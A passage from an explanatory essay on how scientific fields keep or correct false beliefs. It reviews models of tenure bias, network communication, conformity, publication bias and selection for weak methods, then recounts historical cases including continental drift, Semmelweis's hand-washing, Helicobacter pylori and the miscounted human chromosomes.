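The better theory gains ground when the part in curly brackets is positive and loses ground when it is negative. It is zero at the threshold

σ* = ½[1 − (1 − α − β)/((α + β)ε)]

In a field with α = 0.4 and β = 0.5, 60 per cent of the better theory's candidates and 50 per cent of the others would get tenure if there were no bias. With a bias of ε = 0.2, the threshold is ½(1 − 0.1/0.18), or about 22 per cent. If the better theory starts with 10 per cent of the tenured scientists, its candidates succeed 54 per cent of the time and their rivals 58 per cent, so the better theory dies out. If it starts with 30 per cent, the rates are 57 and 54 per cent, and it takes over the field. With ε = 0.1 the formula gives a negative number, so there is no threshold and the better theory takes over however few followers it has at first.

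The economist Milton Friedman argued that the lack of experimental evidence in the social sciences slows the weeding out of false theories but does not prevent it. He was right about an unbiased field, where ε = 0 and the equation reduces to dσ/dt = (1 − α − β)λσ(1 − σ), which is always positive, though small when power is low. If evaluators are biased, low power can make dσ/dt negative. As power falls towards α, the threshold rises to one half even if the bias is slight, so a new theory must have the support of half the field at the very start.

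A rise in power can also rescue a theory that is dying out. Suppose the better theory in the example has shrunk to 5 per cent of the field, with ε = 0.2. If a new instrument raises the field's power from 50 per cent to just over 55 per cent, the theory begins to grow again. Akerlof and Michaillat think Galileo's telescopes helped Copernicus's theory in a similar way. They also show that a field can still get trapped when committees decide on tenure, when the better theory's followers are the more biased side, and when those followers train more students.

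Akerlof and Michaillat point to the same pattern in flour beetles. In the 1950s and 1960s, entomologists at the University of Chicago put two species into jars of flour and expected the fitter one to win. One species always vanished, but it was not always the less fit one. Beetles eat the other species' eggs more readily than their own, so whichever species got ahead tended to get further ahead. *Beetles* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2017), an earlier version of the work, also applies the idea to promotions in organisations. The more levels an organisation has, the more easily people with worse beliefs may capture the top.

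The trap depends on the assumption that nobody ever converts, which Akerlof and Michaillat attribute to Kuhn. But Kuhn thought that most scientists eventually change their minds. The assumption also makes correction implausibly slow. Suppose the field stays about the same size, a tenured career lasts 30 years, and each tenured scientist trains two candidates in that time. Even without bias, the better theory in the example would take about 660 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of the field. If evaluators turned down every candidate who followed the worse theory, it would still take about 110 years. Chemists accepted oxygen far faster than that, so many must have changed their minds. If one in a hundred followers of the worse theory switched to the better one each year, and nobody switched back, the threshold of 22 per cent would disappear.

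Akerlof and Michaillat's model is also awkward for Planck's principle, because the deaths of opponents do not help the better theory. The retirement rate δ does not appear in the equation for σ, since both sides lose members equally fast and newcomers have their advisers' opinions. Retirements can help if newcomers think differently from the people they replace, as they do in a model in *Modelling Epistemic Systems* (Martins, 2018). Its scientists are influenced by their neighbours' opinions, and some also run experiments, which always favour the better theory. Without retirements, clusters of neighbours went on believing the worse theory unless a fairly large share of scientists experimented. The better theory spread much more easily once Martins let old scientists retire and replaced them with newcomers of moderate opinions.

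Nobody has measured α, β and ε for a real field, so it is hard to say which fields are in danger of keeping a false theory. Akerlof and Michaillat offer historical illustrations instead. In 1887 Uriel Crocker, a Boston lawyer, argued that an economy could produce more than people were able and willing to buy. Leading economists dismissed the idea as absurd, and it became respectable only after the Great Depression and the work of John Maynard Keynes. Crocker's case is a reasonable example of a field with too little evidence to settle a dispute, but it does not show that biased tenure decisions were to blame, since he was not an academic.

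### Sharing results and copying colleagues

In other models, scientists do change their minds and learn from their own and their colleagues' experiments, but they may still agree on the wrong answer. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, studied how this depends on who hears about whose results.

In a typical version of his model, doctors choose between an old treatment that works for 50 per cent of patients and a new one that works for 55 per cent. They don't know these rates. Each doctor prescribes whichever treatment seems better, then uses Bayes's rule to revise that opinion in light of their own results and those of colleagues they are in touch with. If every doctor comes to prefer the old treatment, nobody collects any more data on the new one and the mistake becomes permanent.

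Bad luck can easily cause this. In a trial with ten patients, the new treatment will cure fewer than half of them about a quarter of the time. If all doctors see all results, a few such trials early on can lead everyone to abandon the treatment at once. If each doctor hears from only two colleagues, the bad results spread slowly, and someone is likely to keep prescribing the treatment long enough to show that it works. Zollman found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, but that it then takes longer to agree.

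In a 2010 paper quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman compares two ways of keeping both options in use for a while: giving scientists less information, or giving them extreme opinions at the start. Either can help, but together they make the disagreement last too long, and the community does worse than with either alone. A few dogmatic scientists may therefore help a field where everybody reads everything, but hinder one where people already hear little from each other.

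Real scientists should be slow to act on this advice. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2015) found that the benefit of having fewer connections holds only for some values of the model's parameters. Larger trials, for example, might remove it. If each trial has a thousand patients instead of ten, the new treatment will cure fewer than half of them in less than one trial in a thousand. Misleading results are then so rare that isolating scientists from one another mostly causes delay.

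Zollman's doctors care only about curing patients. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, add a wish to do what one's colleagues do. Suppose that, among the colleagues a scientist is in touch with, a used treatment A in the last round and b used treatment B. The scientist compares two values:

value of A = expected success rate of A + k(a − b)

value of B = expected success rate of B + k(b − a)

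The number k measures the desire to conform. Suppose a scientist knows that treatment A works for 50 per cent of patients and treatment B for 55 per cent. Four of the scientist's colleagues use A and one uses B. With k = 0.01, A is worth 0.50 + 0.03 = 0.53 to the scientist and B is worth 0.55 − 0.03 = 0.52, so the scientist uses A despite knowing that B works better.

Weatherall and O'Connor simulated communities of ten scientists with random connections. With almost no conformity (k = 0.0005), every member ended up using the better treatment in 96 per cent of the simulations. With stronger conformity (k = 0.1), this happened in only 55 per cent. Communities did worse when they had more treatments to choose from. With five treatments and k = 0.5, they found the best one 19 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had picked at random. Without conformity, they found it more than 88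 per cent of the time.

In some of these communities, everybody used the worse treatment although some members privately believed the other was better. An outsider who looked only at what the scientists did would think they all agreed. In communities made of two tight groups with a single link between them, strong conformity often left the two groups permanently using different treatments. In the group using the worse treatment, the scientist with the link could see the other group's results and knew which treatment was better, but conformed anyway and so never produced evidence that might have persuaded the rest.

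The fall from 96 to 55 per cent came from assuming a very strong desire to conform (k = 0.1). If one more colleague uses A than B, the comparison shifts by 0.2 in favour of A, four times the real difference between the treatments. Conformity did less damage when the better treatment was much better. The model is therefore most worrying for disputes in which the true difference is small and a scientist loses little by being wrong.

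Scientists may also follow their colleagues because those colleagues seem to be succeeding. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) tested this habit in 2,301 simulations of 20 to 200 scientists each. The simulated scientists ran experiments on an artificial world and built theories as small neural networks, programs that learn patterns from data. From time to time, scientists whose theories were doing badly copied parts of someone else's. In some simulations they strongly preferred theories that looked successful, and in others they chose almost at random.

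A scientist in this model can judge a theory only by how well it fits data already collected. Louis and Dubova could also test it against the rest of the artificial world, where it usually did worse than the scientist believed. The gap grew as the world became more complicated. When scientists copied what appeared successful, the worst quarter of theories improved (copying had a correlation of 0.36 with their true performance), the best quarter got worse (−0.57), and the average hardly changed (−0.05). Scientists gave up bad theories, but they also became more alike and stopped exploring possibilities that might have led to an excellent one.

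Louis and Dubova then used a computer to search for the habits that would make theories look as successful as possible. The best combination was strong copying and the most complicated theories allowed, which were also the theories most likely to fit noise instead of a real pattern. This result depends on scientists rating their theories on the same data they used to build them. They would probably fool themselves less often if they required theories to predict new results correctly, as Lakatos wanted.

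Other models also suggest that it helps to keep several ideas alive. In *Better than Best*, groups whose members adopt a randomly chosen solution that is better than their own can outperform groups whose members always adopt the best one they know of. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues, in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argue that many methods for improving a group's answers work by preserving a variety of solutions until the group agrees. But the community must eventually give up some of its ideas, or it will not have corrected anything.

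### How many positive findings are true

Most scientific errors are single findings, and a field can produce a great many of them without any bias or conformity. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10 per cent are true. Their tests have a power of 50 per cent, so they detect 50 of the 100 true effects. Their false-positive rate is 5 per cent, so they also "detect" 45 of the 900 effects that don't exist. They now have 95 positive findings, of which 50, or about 53 per cent, are true. In general, if h is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, w the power of the tests and f the false-positive rate:

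share of positive findings that are true = hw / [hw + (1 − h)f]

Under the same Bayesian rule, the odds that a hypothesis is true start at 1 to 9, and a positive result multiplies them by w/f, which is 10. Pollanen (2026), in *The Certainty Bound*, calls this ratio the leverage of a test and asks how large it can be. Even tests that never miss a true effect would yield 100 true findings and 45 false ones, so at most 69 per cent of positive findings would be true. Larger samples cannot raise this limit as long as researchers keep the 5 per cent threshold and report only whether a result is significant.

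Researchers can exceed Pollanen's limit by using a stricter threshold or by repeating the study. If they accept only findings that succeed in two independent tests, the leverage is 10 × 10 = 100 and about 92 per cent of accepted findings are true, but they accept only 25 of the 100 true effects instead of 50. The limit also does not apply to researchers who report the full strength of their evidence, which contains more information than a yes-or-no result.

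The formula is hard to apply to a real field because nobody knows what share of the field's hypotheses are true. For psychology before its recent reforms, Pollanen assumes a share of 10 per cent and a typical power of 35 per cent, which would make 44 per cent of positive findings true. The replication rate this predicts is close to the rate a large project measured, but Pollanen acknowledges that other combinations of share and power would fit about as well.

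In some studies the leverage falls as the sample grows. Suppose people who take a vitamin are healthier, but only because they are richer. A very large study will find a link between the vitamin and health whether or not the vitamin does anything, so the link is no evidence that the vitamin works. The leverage is then 1, and positive findings are no more likely to be true than the hypotheses were before they were tested. In *Phantom Evidence*, Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) warn that generative AI can also push the leverage toward 1, because it makes convincing results nearly as easy to produce for false claims as for true ones.

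### When false claims become accepted facts

*Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* models when further studies will fail to expose false findings, like these 45, any time soon. In the model, researchers test a claim repeatedly, and readers adjust their confidence after each published result. Belief rises after a positive result and falls after a negative one, in what mathematicians call a random walk. The walk ends when belief gets so high that the community accepts the claim as a fact, or so low that it rejects it. Positive results always appear in print, but negative ones only sometimes do. Readers don't know this and treat the published results as complete.

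Suppose researchers test a false claim 100 times, with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent and a power of 60 per cent. They should get about 5 positive results and 95 negative ones. A positive result is 12 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so it multiplies readers' odds by 12. A negative result divides them by about 2.4. If journals publish all 5 positive results and only 10 of the negative ones, the odds in favour of the false claim rise more than fortyfold. If they publish 19 of the negative ones along with the 5 positive ones, the odds fall more than fiftyfold.

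With these error rates and a demanding standard of proof, *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* finds that a false claim is likely to become an accepted fact unless negative results are at least 20 per cent as likely to be published as positive ones. Some actual literatures fall below this threshold. Among antidepressant trials registered with the American drug regulator, 37 of the 38 positive trials were published as positive, but only 3 of the 24 negative trials were published as negative. Another 5 negative trials were published in a form that made them look positive.

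Requiring more evidence before accepting a claim may not help. If too few negative results are published, the average published result raises belief in a false claim, and a higher standard of evidence only delays its acceptance. True claims are unlikely to be rejected, since publication bias favours them. The community's initial opinion seldom matters much. This agrees with the Bayesian argument that evidence eventually outweighs prejudice, except that here the evidence itself is misleading.

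Flexible analysis, in which researchers try several analyses and report the best one, makes the problem far worse. If tests have 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-positive rate, journals need to publish only about 9 per cent of negative results for belief in a false claim to stop rising on average. If flexible analysis raises the false-positive rate to 25 per cent while readers still assume 5 per cent, journals need to publish about 59 per cent of them.

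Journals may become more willing to print negative results as a claim becomes famous, because a failure is then surprising. Evolutionary biologists once proposed that animals with symmetrical bodies are more attractive to mates. The first published studies all reported strong effects, and negative ones appeared in growing numbers only after the idea was established. When the modellers included this change in what journals print, false claims became accepted facts much less often. *Why Selective Publication of Statistically Significant Results Can Be Effective* simulated a stricter rule, under which journals print only results that contradict the prevailing view. The random walk could never end under that rule, because every step would have to go against current belief.

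The danger also depends on readers not knowing how many negative results are missing. If they knew, they could allow for them, but in practice the number is hard to find out. The model also assumes that researchers test each claim until the community accepts or rejects it, whereas real researchers often lose interest and leave a doubtful claim unsettled. Since the model covers only modest claims, it gives no reason to doubt that smoking causes cancer, a claim that has survived an enormous amount of research and well-funded efforts to discredit it.

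Even if all results were published and everybody was honest, a community could replicate its findings reliably and still miss the truth. In *Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework*, Devezer, Nardin and colleagues (2018) simulated a community that compares statistical models two at a time and keeps the winner as its consensus. A replication repeats the same comparison with new data. If both models are false, as in the 60 per cent coin example, one may still win every time, so the replication will succeed. The community found the true model sooner when it included scientists who did innovative research.

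### Weak methods and the studies built on them

The models so far treat the quality of research as fixed. In *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath let it change. Their simulated laboratories differ in how much effort they put into each study. Careful ones make fewer false discoveries but finish fewer studies. Laboratories that publish more also produce more new laboratories, which inherit their methods. Over time careless methods spread, even though nobody cheats or sets out to do bad work.

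An invented example shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose 10 per cent of hypotheses are true. A careful laboratory tests 10 a year, with 80 per cent power and a 5 per cent false-positive rate, and gets about 1.3 positive findings, of which 64 per cent are true. A careless one tests 30 a year, with 50 per cent power and a 20 per cent false-positive rate, and gets about 7 positive findings, of which 22 per cent are true. If universities count positive papers, the careless laboratory looks five times as good, and its students will get most of the jobs.

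In Smaldino and McElreath's simulations, replication slowed the decline in the quality of methods but did not stop it. This result assumes that careers depend on the number of positive papers and that young scientists copy the methods of the laboratory that trained them. If employers could recognise and reward careful work, the same process would spread good methods. As in Akerlof and Michaillat's model, the rules for promotion determine what a field will believe a generation later, but here the damage does not require favouritism.

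False findings can also mislead the researchers who build on them. In Pollanen's model, a follow-up hypothesis can be true only if the finding it builds on is true. Suppose 53 per cent of a field's published findings are true, and half of the hypotheses that build on true findings are also true. Then about 26 per cent of follow-up hypotheses are true. With a leverage of 10, about 78 per cent of positive follow-up studies will be right, rising to about 87 per cent in the next round and approaching 89 per cent in later rounds.

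The same process can also lower the share of true findings. Pollanen's example is the search for single genes behind complex traits, with an illustrative leverage of 7 and a 10 per cent chance that a follow-up to a true finding is itself true. If 12.5 per cent of the first findings are true, the share falls to 8.1 per cent in the next generation, then to 5.4 and 3.7. Whenever the leverage multiplied by that chance is 1 or less (here it is 0.7), the share keeps falling until almost none of the field's findings are true. Pollanen says such fields cannot recover by gradual improvement, and notes that gene research escaped by adopting a far stricter threshold for significance.

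That conclusion leaves out one of the main ways scientists discover errors. When a follow-up study fails in Pollanen's model, nobody loses confidence in the finding it built on. Real researchers often do, as Peterson and Panofsky's interviews with laboratory scientists showed. If ten laboratories try to build on a false finding and nine fail, the failures are evidence against it, provided other scientists hear about them. So the downward spiral is most plausible in fields where researchers publish the few successes but not the failures.

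### The stock of false findings

The number of false findings in circulation at any time depends on how many researchers produce and how long each one lasts. If a field publishes the same number every year, then:

false findings in circulation = new false findings per year × average years until the field drops them

A field that produces 100 false findings a year, each lasting 10 years on average, has 1,000 in circulation. It could halve this number by making half as many mistakes or by correcting them twice as fast. The easier option will differ from field to field, but reformers who think only about preventing errors overlook faster correction.

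An average lifetime of 10 years can hide errors that last much longer. Suppose 90 of the 100 false findings last one year each and the other 10 last 91 years. The average is still 10 years and there are still 1,000 in circulation, but 910 of them are errors that outlast most careers, even though nine in ten new errors are gone within a year. If the field never corrects 5 of each year's 100 errors, the total grows by 5 every year without limit. The formula does not determine how long real errors last. That evidence has to come from cases in which historians can date both the contrary evidence and the change of mind.

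## Historical cases in which the evidence prevailed

### Continental drift

In 1912 most geologists believed that the continents had always been where they are now. Many explained mountains as wrinkles in the crust of a cooling, shrinking planet. That year the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single mass, which he later called Pangaea, and had since drifted apart. Geologists argued about the idea in the 1920s and mostly rejected it. They accepted a different version of it within a few years in the late 1960s.

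Other people had noticed that Brazil fits neatly into the coast of Africa, but Wegener gathered much more evidence. According to Works in Progress' *On the origin of continents* (2026), he pointed out that rock formations in South Africa resume in Argentina. Glaciers had left traces in South America, Africa, India and Australia, at latitudes where they could not have formed. Fossils of the same species turned up on continents thousands of miles apart, and corals had once grown in places that are now too cold for them.

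Geologists had already explained the fossils by supposing that plants and animals had crossed the oceans on land bridges that later sank. They named these bridges, calling the one between Africa and Brazil Archhelenis, as Pellegrini (2019) recounts in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*. But continental rock is lighter than the ocean floor, and nobody could explain how a strip of it spanning an ocean had sunk.

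Wegener's own physics was no better. He thought that the continents push through the ocean floor like icebreakers, driven by the tides and the earth's spin. In 1924 the British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys replied that the ocean floor has heights and hollows as large as those on land, which would flatten out if the floor were soft enough for a continent to plough through. Le Pichon, who helped to create the modern theory of moving continents, says in *The "revolution" of Plate Tectonics in earth sciences* (2013) that this simple objection was fatal to Wegener's model. Wegener also relied on measurements that seemed to show Greenland moving away from Europe by ten metres a year. Continents move 1.5 to 5 centimetres a year, so the figure was hundreds of times too high.

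In 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a symposium on continental drift, after which most North American geologists considered the matter closed. The critic Rollin Chamberlin called Wegener's hypothesis "foot-loose" and complained that it was less tied down by "awkward, ugly facts" than its rivals were. *What Kind of Revolution Occurred in Geology?* (Ruse, 1981) quotes this remark and cites a historian of the subject who remembered her colleagues laughing heartily at the idea.

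### Why geologists disagreed by region

Continental drift had more support elsewhere. A minority of European geologists kept working on it, and a larger share of geologists in Europe's colonies and former colonies supported it. The South African Alexander du Toit travelled to South America to compare its rocks with those at home, and in 1927 he published the many matches he had found. A year later the British geologist Arthur Holmes suggested that slow currents of hot rock inside the earth carry the continents.

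Wegener's lack of a workable mechanism was certainly a fault in his theory, but it is inadequate as the usual explanation for the rejection. Holmes supplied a much better mechanism only two years after the symposium, and it converted few people. Geologists had also accepted that ice once covered much of northern Europe long before they knew what causes ice ages. The missing mechanism also cannot explain the regional split, because South Africans had no better mechanism than Americans did.

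The historian Naomi Oreskes points instead to differences in method. As Pellegrini summarises her argument, American geologists tried to work out the earth's history from physical evidence they observed, while Europeans were more willing to reason from the laws of physics and chemistry. Americans with such habits would naturally distrust a sweeping theory by a meteorologist who had taken much of his evidence from other people's books. But du Toit's comparison was patient fieldwork of the kind they admired, and it did not persuade most of them either.

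Another historian, Henry Frankel, thinks that geologists' views on continental drift depended on the rocks near their homes. Geologists had no standard way of taking notes, so two people could visit the same site and return with very different descriptions. Most of them worked close to home and trusted only the colleagues they knew. If the local rocks posed no puzzle that drift would solve, they had little reason to take it seriously. Works in Progress finds this explanation appealing but objects that Frankel does not specify what the local puzzles were. The best evidence for his view may be that American geologists who travelled to Antarctica often came to support drift. They had the same training as their colleagues but had seen different rocks. However, people who choose to go to Antarctica may already be more adventurous thinkers.

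Geologists were right to reject Wegener's claim that the continents had ploughed through the ocean floor. But there was good evidence that the continents had moved, and the main rival theory required land bridges to sink in a way that contradicted physics, so a fair-minded geologist in 1926 should have left that question open. The ridicule was unreasonable, but it may not have caused much of the delay, because the evidence that eventually decided the matter came from instruments and ships that nobody had in 1926.

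### The sea floor

When molten rock cools, it takes on the direction of the earth's magnetic field. In the 1950s scientists built instruments sensitive enough to read this faint record, and found that rocks of different ages from the same place pointed to different positions for the magnetic pole. Rocks from different continents also gave different paths for the pole, which made sense if the continents had moved and not just the pole. By 1964, when the Royal Society held a symposium on continental drift in London, almost all the British scientists there had accepted that continents move, but most of the Americans had not.

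Meanwhile the American navy was paying for nearly 90 per cent of academic oceanography, partly because it wanted magnetic maps to help submarines navigate. Oceanographers discovered a valley about 60,000 kilometres long, running along the crests of underwater mountain ranges through all the oceans. They also found surprisingly little mud on the ocean floor. If the floor were as old as the continents, billions of years of erosion should have buried it deeply.

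In 1960 Harry Hess of Princeton circulated an explanation he modestly called "geopoetry". He proposed that hot rock rises at the valley, forms new ocean floor, spreads outwards on both sides and eventually sinks back into the earth at deep ocean trenches. The continents are carried along by this movement, so they don't have to plough through anything and Jeffreys's objection no longer applies.

Hess's idea soon led to a test. The earth's magnetic field reverses its direction every few hundred thousand years. If new floor keeps forming at the ridges, it should carry parallel stripes of alternating magnetisation, and the stripes on one side of a ridge should mirror those on the other. Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge published a version of this prediction in 1963. Lawrence Morley in Canada had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper, and he was told it was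 better suited to a cocktail party. Le Pichon remembers reading Vine and Matthews's paper when it came out and says that, as far as he knows, none of his colleagues seriously discussed it.

Le Pichon, a young researcher at the Lamont Geological Observatory, believed in fixed continents. In 1965 he calculated how much heat should flow through the sea floor if Hess was right, and got three times as much as his colleague Marcus Langseth had measured. He concluded in his doctoral thesis that Hess was wrong. A year later Dan McKenzie, who already believed Hess, made the same calculation and got the right answer by assuming that the rock below was at 550 degrees instead of about 1,500. Le Pichon's temperature was much closer to the truth. He reached the wrong conclusion because neither man knew that seawater circulates through the hot rock and carries away much of the heat. Scientists discovered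 this only after 1969.

Le Pichon defended his thesis in April 1966. When he returned to Lamont in May, Walter Pitman showed him a thousand-kilometre magnetic profile that the research ship *Eltanin* had recorded across a ridge in the South Pacific. The profile was almost perfectly symmetrical, and its stripes matched the dates of magnetic reversals that other scientists had worked out from lava and from cores of ocean mud. Le Pichon went home and admitted to his wife that Hess was right and his own thesis had reached the wrong conclusion. At a conference in New York that November, the chairman, Edward Bullard, could not find any scientist willing to defend the idea that continents are fixed.

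Over the next two years McKenzie, Le Pichon and Jason Morgan, among others, turned Hess's idea into plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's surface consists of rigid plates that move over the globe. Geologists set aside several awkward facts, including the missing heat and the undisturbed mud in some of the trenches where the sea floor was supposed to be sinking, and explained them later. Nobody measured the speed of the plates directly until the 1980s.

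Some scientists never accepted continental drift. In 1969 Jeffreys was still complaining of "biased propaganda" for it. Maurice Ewing, the director of Lamont, had sent out ships that collected much of the decisive data, but until his death in 1974 he hoped that the next voyage would refute the theory. Many other opponents changed their minds. Tuzo Wilson defended fixed continents before becoming a leading advocate of sea-floor spreading, and James Gilluly, who had rejected drift in early editions of his textbook, later wrote that plate tectonics was about as well demonstrated as anything in geology. Vine and McKenzie were in their twenties when they took up the idea, but Hess and Wilson were in their fifties.

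Pellegrini doubts that geologists accepted continental drift because of the evidence. He cites a survey of American geologists in which 22 per cent had accepted drift before 1961 and about 87 per cent by 1977. The recent converts knew as little of the new research as those who still rejected drift, while most of those who knew the research well had accepted drift before 1970. Pellegrini concludes that evidence mainly encourages people who already agree with it. He gives more weight to a broad shift towards thinking of nature as changeable, and to supporters of drift taking university teaching posts. But the survey fits a simpler explanation, in which the specialists examined the evidence and everyone else followed them. A slow cultural shift also cannot explain why Le Pichon changed his mind in May 1966, a month after defending a thesis in which he argued the opposite.

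Geologists took about 55 years to accept continental drift after Wegener's article, or 10 to 15 years after the magnetic evidence of the 1950s. The shorter figure better measures how slowly they responded, because before the 1950s they had a strong case against the only version of drift most of them had heard.

### Childbed fever

Doctors in the nineteenth century also rejected a true claim partly because its author could not explain it, but they had better evidence than the geologists and much more to lose by ignoring it. In the 1840s the General Hospital in Vienna had two maternity clinics, one staffed by doctors and medical students and the other by midwives. Childbed fever, an infection that follows birth, was far more common in the doctors' clinic. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times* puts the death rate in the midwives' clinic at 3 to 4 per cent, about a third of the rate in the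 doctors' clinic.

Most doctors blamed the disease on bad air, or on obscure influences from the weather, the earth and the heavens. An official commission in 1846 blamed foreigners, poor ventilation and dirty linen. Ignaz Semmelweis, an assistant physician in the doctors' clinic, ruled out the weather because it was the same at both clinics. In March 1847 a colleague, Jakob Kolletschka, died after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy, and his body showed the same damage as the women's. Semmelweis concluded that doctors and students were carrying "cadaverous particles" on their hands from the corpses to the women. In mid-May he made them wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

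Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, recalculated the death rates in the doctors' clinic from his records:

| Period | What happened in the clinic | Deaths | Women | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 to October 1846 | Regular autopsies, no chlorine | 2,117 | 18,793 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 to March 1847 | An assistant who rarely did autopsies replaced Semmelweis | 75 | 1,523 | 4.9% |
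| April 1847 | Semmelweis was back | 57 | 312 | 18.3% |
| May 1847 | Hand-washing began in the middle of the month | 36 | 294 | 12.2% |
| June 1847 to February 1849 | Hand-washing | 122 | 6,189 | 2.0% |

At the old rate, about 700 of the last group would have died. The winter of 1846–47 provides nearly as strong evidence that Semmelweis had been killing his own patients, since deaths fell when the autopsies became rare and rose again when he returned.

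Before the reform, the hospital often moved sick women out of the doctors' clinic and counted their deaths elsewhere, so the clinic's early death rates are probably too low. If these transfers continued after the reform, they might have created a false improvement. But Stang and colleagues calculate that, to explain the improvement in 1848, the hospital would have had to move another 360 dying women, eight times the number of deaths it recorded in the clinic, which they think unrealistic. Healthier women may also have managed to avoid the doctors' clinic because of its reputation. This weakens the comparison between the two clinics, but it would not explain why deaths in the doctors' clinic fell so suddenly in June 1847.

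Stang and colleagues give several reasons why leading doctors were unconvinced. Semmelweis asked them to give up the accepted theories of the disease without offering a new one that explained what the particles were or how they killed. Few doctors were used to statistical arguments. Semmelweis did not publish his full account until 1861, in a long and repetitive book, and he insulted his critics. To accept his claim, doctors also had to admit that they had infected their own patients.

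Because Semmelweis published so late, many doctors knew his work only secondhand. An American journal notice of 1852, *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, called his evidence "overwhelming" but presented it as proof that doctors carry the disease from patient to patient. *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis* explains that contagion was a very controversial idea on the European continent. Semmelweis also insisted that decaying matter caused every case, when doctors generally expected a disease to have many causes.

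Some of Semmelweis's opponents may have accepted more than they admitted. *Ignaz Semmelweis*, an article on how his colleagues treated him, says they opposed him in public but used his methods in private. He died in an asylum in 1865 of an infected wound.

About 30 years after Semmelweis introduced hand-washing, Louis Pasteur grew a bacterium, *Streptococcus pyogenes*, from the blood of a woman with childbed fever. Germ theory explained why hand-washing worked and why corpses were not the only source of infection. In the autumn of 1847, Semmelweis had traced new deaths to a living patient with a discharging tumour and another with an infected knee. He had to widen his theory from corpses to any decaying matter, but doctors who knew about bacteria would expect living patients to spread them too.

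Doctors had some excuse for doubting Semmelweis's theory, but much less for refusing to wash their hands. Hand-washing seemed to have cut the death rate by about 9 percentage points. A doctor who gave Semmelweis only a one in ten chance of being right should still have expected hand-washing to save roughly one woman in a hundred, and it required only a basin of chlorine solution. Alexander Gordon of Aberdeen had suspected in 1795 that doctors and midwives spread childbed fever, as had Oliver Wendell Holmes of Boston in 1843. The error lasted another 30 years after Semmelweis's figures.

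### Stomach ulcers

The discovery that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers is often told as another story of stubborn doctors. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed ulcers on stomach acid, stress or both. In 1954 Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomach linings, but he had used a stain that does not reliably reveal spiral bacteria. In the popular version, his mistake halted research on bacteria for about 30 years, and doctors then laughed at the two Australians who found them. Kevin Zollman used Palmer's study as a real example of a danger in his model, in which a misleading result spreads so widely that everybody abandons the better option.

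Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, tested the first half of this story. They searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, while 145 mentioned acid. Palmer could hardly have ended work on a theory that almost nobody was pursuing. The search left out papers that were in other languages or missing from the database, but the popular version could be right only if the sample was badly unrepresentative.

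Researchers had dropped the bacterial theory for understandable reasons. Early in the century they blamed the wrong microbes, and others could not reproduce their results. In 1940 two American doctors, Freedberg and Barron, found spiral bacteria in about 40 per cent of the stomachs they examined, but their study was small and inconclusive. They also warned that the sort of stain Palmer later used was unsuitable, and Palmer used it although he cited their paper. Meanwhile, treatments that reduced acid helped patients. From the 1940s surgeons cut the vagus nerve, which stimulates the stomach to produce acid, and this remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s.

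In 1982 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, working in Perth, grew the bacterium now called *Helicobacter pylori* from stomach samples. In their first study, all 13 patients with an ulcer in the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine, had the bacterium. But Marshall later wrote that gastroenterologists would not accept a revolution on the basis of "13 patients from Perth", according to the Lasker Foundation's *Gut feeling*. In 1983 a conference turned down their paper.

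Marshall then drank a broth of the bacteria. The Biomedical Scientist's *Acute gastritis and Nobel Prize* reports that he was vomiting after five days, and that a biopsy after ten showed his stomach was inflamed and full of bacteria. This was good evidence that the bacterium can inflame a healthy stomach, but not that it causes ulcers, because he did not get one. Many people carry the bacterium all their lives without an ulcer, and it was still possible that the bacterium merely thrived in stomachs that were already damaged.

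Doctors could settle this by killing the bacterium and waiting to see whether the ulcers came back. Marshall's group published such a trial in 1988. Within a year, ulcers had returned in about a fifth of the patients who had cleared the bacterium and more than four-fifths of those who still had it. In an Austrian trial published in 1993, fewer than one in ten patients on antibiotics relapsed within a year, compared with more than eight in ten on a placebo. In February 1994, a panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for all ulcer patients with the infection.

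Expert opinion therefore took 12 years to change after Marshall and Warren grew the bacterium, and six after the 1988 trial. Tanenbaum (2005), in *Delayed Gratification*, says that "decades passed" before most doctors prescribed antibiotics, but the article appeared only 22 years after 1983, the year it gives for the discovery. Ordinary doctors were certainly slower than the experts. In *Helicobacter pylori and Peptic Ulcer Disease*, the CDC, the American public health agency, complained that nobody had told doctors and patients the good news.

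A few researchers still disagree. *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder*, published in May 2026, argues that doctors have mistaken an association for a cause and that the infection may only keep existing ulcers from healing. The first objection would have been fair in 1983, but it is much weaker now that trials have found that ulcers stopped coming back after doctors removed the bacterium. Those trials do leave room for stress, acid and painkillers to play a part.

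### Forty-eight chromosomes

Wegener, Semmelweis and Marshall all had opponents, but hardly anyone defended the wrong count of human chromosomes, which lasted for more than 30 years. Humans have 46 of these bundles of DNA in the nucleus of each cell. In 1921 the Texan biologist Theophilus Painter reported in *The Y-chromosome in mammals* that his counts ranged from 45 to 48, although he had found only 46 in the clearest cells. Two years later he settled on 48. According to *History and evolution of cytogenetics*, at least 40 studies confirmed this number over the next 33 years.

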